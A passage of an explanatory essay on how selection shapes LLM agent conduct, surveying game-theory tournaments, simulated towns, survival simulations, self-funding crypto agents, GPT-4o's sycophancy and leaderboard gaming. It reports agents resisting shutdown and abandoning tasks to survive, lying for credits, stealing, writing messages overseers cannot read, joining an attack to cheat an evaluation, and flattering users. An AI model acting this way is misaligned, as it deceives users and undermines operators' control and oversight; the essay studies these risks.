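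It isn't clear how much of the growth came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The copying term in the Price equation therefore had opposite signs in the two populations. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and propose testing new agents against a fixed set of partners. Choosing the survivors at random would be another useful control.

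In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended up richer on average with this option, although they punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause the improvement, or it may have been due to chance, since results varied widely between runs. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. When the visible record was instead shortened to a single round, Claude's cooperation grew less and Gemini's did not grow at all.

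### Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

Retaliation matters more when the game is likely to continue. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while steady defection earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. If that chance is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3.

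In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments under both conditions. Each began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten fixed programs, two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and two running GPT-4o mini. One of the programs was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The researchers told the language models the probability that the game would end and instructed them to maximise their scores. The models chose every move themselves. After each phase, the researchers multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of that type's relative score, then rounded the results to keep the total at 24.

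When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated on 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini on 88%. After five phases, Gemini had two agents left and GPT-4o mini had three. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini cooperated on only 2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96%. GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase, and Gemini had 16 of the 24 places by the last phase.

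The first tournament produced two cooperative survivors with similar records, and the difference between them appeared only when the rules changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament just once, so the exact population counts mean little, but Gemini's drop from 85% to 2% is too large to dismiss as noise.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had each model write complete strategies in advance: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. A model then turned these into code. Each simulated population had 12 players, each assigned one of the three attitudes. At every step, the program copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. The process ended when all 12 had the same attitude.

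*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and ran each condition 500 times. The table shows how often aggressive players took over when the models received the standard prompt. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Strategies written by | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with errors |
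|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

The payoffs explain the low figures. In a population with four players of each kind, each player's score is the sum of its average payoffs per round in matches against the other 11. One of Claude's cooperative players scores about 28.5 and an aggressive player scores 18.0, so the cooperative player is about 1.6 times as likely to leave a copy. It scores higher because cooperative and neutral players nearly always cooperate with one another, while aggressive players mostly end up in mutual defection.

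Errors weaken this advantage, because a strategy that retaliates against defection also retaliates against accidents. With errors and an aggressive majority, the results are only slightly better than chance. Errors mostly stop selection from favouring cooperation, rather than making it favour aggression.

Cooperative strategies have an advantage partly because the models write poor aggressive ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude to criticise and rewrite its strategies, aggressive players that began in the majority took over in 59% of runs without errors, up from 12%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.4 points a round against one another, where constant defection would have earned 1. They must often have cooperated, so their takeover did not mean that cooperation had collapsed.

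*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a larger population of 512 simulated users, who tend to copy assistants that earn more in group dilemmas such as sharing a common resource. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models made outcomes worse in that study. The two studies differ in population size, selection rule and game, so comparing them does not show which of these matters.

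A model's current behaviour can also be a poor guide to what selection would favour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), larger payoffs made five language models more cooperative on average but pushed simulated evolution among fixed rules towards defection.

### Repeated contact, reputation, punishment and the judge

| Experiment | What decides success | Same partner again? | Can others see past conduct? | Result |
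|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolving Deception* | A client that hears only claims | No | No | More false claims |
| El and Zou | An audience that reads only the messages | No | No | More false claims in most cases |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Units held at the end | No | Yes | Cooperation grew in some Claude runs |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending | Points from actual moves | Yes, for about nine rounds | Only the current partner | Mostly cooperative survivors |
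| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 75% chance of ending | Points from actual moves | Rarely | Only the current partner | Defectors took over |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Points from actual moves | Yes, for 1,000 rounds | Only the current partner | Aggressive players usually lost out, unless errors were common |

These experiments also used different models and measured different behaviours, such as defecting in a game or lying, so comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. The tournaments provide evidence that repeated contact matters, and the donor game suggests that a longer visible record helps. Costly punishment is not a dependable remedy, because it helped one model's groups and hurt another's.

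None of these studies varied who judges success, although this may be the most important difference between them. In the games, a program calculates the payoffs from what the agents did and shows partners an accurate history, so an agent can't gain by misreporting its moves. In the bidding and marketing experiments, success depends on what a client or audience believes. Deployed agents' success will often depend on beliefs too, because customers rely on descriptions and reviews that a seller's agent may have written.

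Researchers could test this by adding returning clients to the bidding experiment. Some clients would see an accurate record of each bidder's past jobs, others a record written by the bidder, and the rest no record. If accurate records reduced false claims and self-written ones did not, that would suggest reputation protects clients only when agents can't write their own records.

Cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent different firms and collude on prices. In prisoner's dilemma terms, two sellers that both keep prices high are cooperating, and one that undercuts the other is defecting. A selection rule that rewarded the sellers' joint profits would favour pairs that overcharged their customers.

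## Survival in simulated worlds and in deployment

In the bidding contests and the donor game, researchers decided in advance what counted as success. Other researchers have come closer to ecosystem selection by putting agents in open-ended simulated worlds, where an agent mainly has to stay alive, or by releasing them onto the internet, where they need money to keep running.

### Five towns of ten agents

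In May 2026 the New York company Emergence AI published the results of Emergence World, a set of five simulated towns with ten agents each. In four towns, all the agents ran on a single language model, a different one for each town, and the fifth town mixed the four models. The towns otherwise had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and the company planned to run each for 15 days.

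Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits, and every few days the agents presented their recent achievements and voted on who deserved more. An agent could also ask others for credits or steal them. The agents could vote to remove an agent with a 70% majority. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching one another, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings.

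| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |

The crime counts come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The numbers of survivors and deceptions come from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The count of 352 crimes in the mixed town is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

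Emergence AI's paper reports ten survivors in each of the Claude and Gemini towns. Gizmodo also reported that all the Gemini agents survived. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, called Claude the only model to keep all ten agents while recording no crimes, which is easy to misread as meaning that the Gemini town lost some.

Survival was only weakly related to lawful conduct in these towns. One of the two towns that kept everyone alive had no crimes and the other had the most, while the two that lost everyone had 183 and two. The Gemini and Grok towns had the same crime rate, about 46 a day, although the Gemini town lost nobody and the Grok town lasted four days. Agents died when they ran out of energy or lost a vote, so breaking the law did not in itself kill an agent.

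The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but this isn't much evidence of restraint either. They cast no votes and did not take the actions they needed to survive, and an agent that does very little will break few rules, just as a scaffold that refuses every question will give no harmful answers.

### Lies that the crime count missed

The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had run out of credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit from each of them, when the simulation's ledger showed that it still had credits. Credits paid for energy, so these lies could help an agent stay alive.

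Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deceptions among some 70,000 actions, then checked the flagged statements against the simulation's records. They excluded another 11 flagged statements from the Claude town because agents had made them in declared experiments on whether others would believe false claims.

The figure of 18 makes the Claude town look worse than it was, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. All 29 flagged statements came from about six episodes. Ten agents talking for 15 days also have more chances to lie than ten agents that die within a week. The check could have missed subtler lies in any of the towns, such as misleading omissions.

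### What happened in the mixed town

According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But the paper also reports that one of the two Claude agents committed no offences. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned Kade's home twice. This looks more like retaliation than a general change in norms.

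The Grok agents changed much more. In their own town, 4.6% of their actions were violations, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles, so some of the difference may come from the roles.

Some of the roles encouraged misconduct. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". All the agents also had to maintain an "influence" level. Their prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, but also listed physical violence as a crime. The designers supplied the crime tools on purpose, to create moral dilemmas. The crime counts therefore show how each model handled conflicting instructions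 and do not estimate how often it would break rules in ordinary work.

### Why the towns show little about selection

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and reports the same broad pattern each time, but its figures come from one run per town. It used cheaper versions of the models, not each developer's best, and Akkil and colleagues say the results are not a ranking of models. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, and the company's own post ends with a call for formally verified safety systems.

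Even with more runs, the towns could not show what selection favours over generations, because no agent reproduced. The agents could vote to create new agents, and those in the mixed town approved one called Lux, but no town gained a member.

The towns were therefore survival filters, but in four of the five, either every agent survived or every agent died, so the filter could not have changed the final population's average conduct. The differences between those towns are differences between models. Only the mixed town had both outcomes, with three survivors and seven deaths. Comparing those two groups would give better evidence about survival and conduct than comparing the towns does, though ten agents are too few for a firm answer.

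### The September sequel

The company released Emergence World 2 in September 2026, with newer models and a 16-day run. Barkley counts seven simulated worlds, but La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight, seven with a single model each and one with a mix of models.

The world that ran on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, while every other world lasted more than two weeks. Worlds running on two versions of Grok have now collapsed after about four days. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the models' training or their response to this particular prompt. The GPT world survived this time, but it ran on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than GPT-5-mini.

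The researchers also staged emergencies, including phishing attacks and a false report that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group. When the agents believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

The most widely reported finding was that the agents' messages became hard to read. According to La Nación, the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, the share almost always stayed below 5%. Those two worlds also lasted, so agents did not need obscure language to survive.

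The company's researchers said that the agents had tried to conceal their activities. Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups settle on shared words, disagrees in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). He points out that nobody has shown that these agents hid anything deliberately. The researchers' study is a preprint, and they ran each world only once. Some of the new phrases may have encouraged good conduct. Agents in one world used "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to warn that others would remember what an agent had done.

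Still, people cannot easily judge a surviving agent's conduct if they can't read half of what it writes. An agent may also behave differently in a group than it does alone. Baronchelli cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents hoped to cheat on an evaluation they were taking. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined in because helping the group seemed useful, which a test of one agent alone would not have revealed.

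### When staying alive means disobeying

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents move around a grid gathering sugar to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a similar world. The agents used up energy and died when they ran out. They could gather food, share it, attack one another or reproduce. When food was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced without being told to. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate rose above 80% in the strongest models.

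This is far higher than the 9–14% in the earlier simulations of survival pressure, so such figures depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Neither is a good estimate of how often agents would harm one another in real use.

Masumori and Ikegami also instructed agents to fetch a treasure. All of them complied when the path was safe, but compliance fell to 33% when it led through lethal poison, because many agents abandoned the task to avoid dying.

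In such a world, survival can be evidence that an agent does not follow instructions. Suppose 100 agents receive the order, 33 obey, and the poison kills 30 of them. The survivors are 67 agents that disobeyed and 3 that obeyed, so the obedient share falls from 33% to 4%. If each survivor left copies that behaved as it did, the next generation would hardly ever fetch the treasure.

Whether disobedience is bad behaviour here depends on what the operator wants. Few people would want an expensive robot to destroy itself on a minor errand. But an operator may need an agent to carry out a task that ends in the agent's shutdown, and this kind of filter would remove the agents willing to do that.

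Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' original training on large amounts of text. The models already tended to avoid death when they entered the simulation, so selection did not have to create that tendency.

### Agents that have to raise money

In Spore.fun, AI agents compete to survive and reproduce, using real money. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which provides secure computing for blockchain projects, developed the contest, and Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*. The agents had their own social media accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. They ran inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that protect a program from interference even by the machine's owner.

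Each agent had a token that people could buy and sell. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two offspring once its token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000. Holders of the parent's token voted on what the offspring would be like, and agents that performed poorly dropped out. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that the selection pressure came from markets, online attention and interaction with people and other agents rather than a fixed benchmark.

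The successful agents had to be good at getting people to buy their tokens and keep the price up, which doesn't require earning anything or doing useful work. A fully diluted valuation is the current price multiplied by the total number of tokens that will ever exist. If that total is a billion and the last token sold for a twentieth of a cent, the valuation is $500,000, even if buyers have spent only a few thousand dollars altogether. An agent could reach the threshold by being useful, being funny, making false promises or launching during a boom in cryptocurrency prices.

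People partly controlled what was passed on in Spore.fun, because token holders chose the offspring's characteristics. These holders had a financial reason to prefer traits that would raise the token's price.

If the surviving agents are very good at attracting attention, selection may have favoured that skill. But the underlying model may have learned it in training, or the creators may have asked for it in the prompts. The survivors may also have been lucky, with the skill making no difference. Observing the survivors cannot distinguish these explanations, because all of them are consistent with the same survivors. Researchers would need records of every agent that started, including the failures. They would also need several populations grown from the same founders, with agents in some populations reproducing regardless of price.

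By 2026, agents could buy their own computing more easily. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that services such as Venice.ai sell access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent with a funded wallet can pay for the model it runs on. The paper gives Spore.fun as a live example of agents that pay for themselves and that no human can stop. An agent that had behaved well only because people could switch it off would no longer have that reason.

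An agent that can pay for computing may not earn enough to keep doing so, and where the money comes from determines what selection favours. Agents will last by doing good work if customers pay for work they can check, or by attracting speculation if speculators pay. A creator who covers an agent's bills can keep it running whether or not it does anything well.

### Selection by users and leaderboards

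Most deployed AI systems don't have to earn enough to cover their running costs. Companies decide which versions to keep, partly based on what users seem to like, and users can reward flattery as well as good work. El and Zou found a related problem when they trained models on the preferences of simulated audiences.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

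OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the update did well on automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

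The update had therefore passed every test OpenAI used to decide whether to release it, and user approval had counted in its favour in both training and the trial. OpenAI could reverse the mistake quickly because it controlled which version ran on its servers.

This case is easier to interpret than Spore.fun because OpenAI knew what it had changed and could compare the two versions. But it had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so it could not say exactly how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

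Leaderboards also influence which models companies release and which ones customers choose. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could privately test many variants on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

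Testing so many variants raises the published score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance typically shifts each one's score by 10 points up or down. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the variants' true level, whereas the score of a company that tests only one variant will not be inflated.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that even limited extra training data from the Arena could improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. New votes on the winning variant would remove the 20-point bonus from luck, but not an advantage that came from learning what Arena visitors like.
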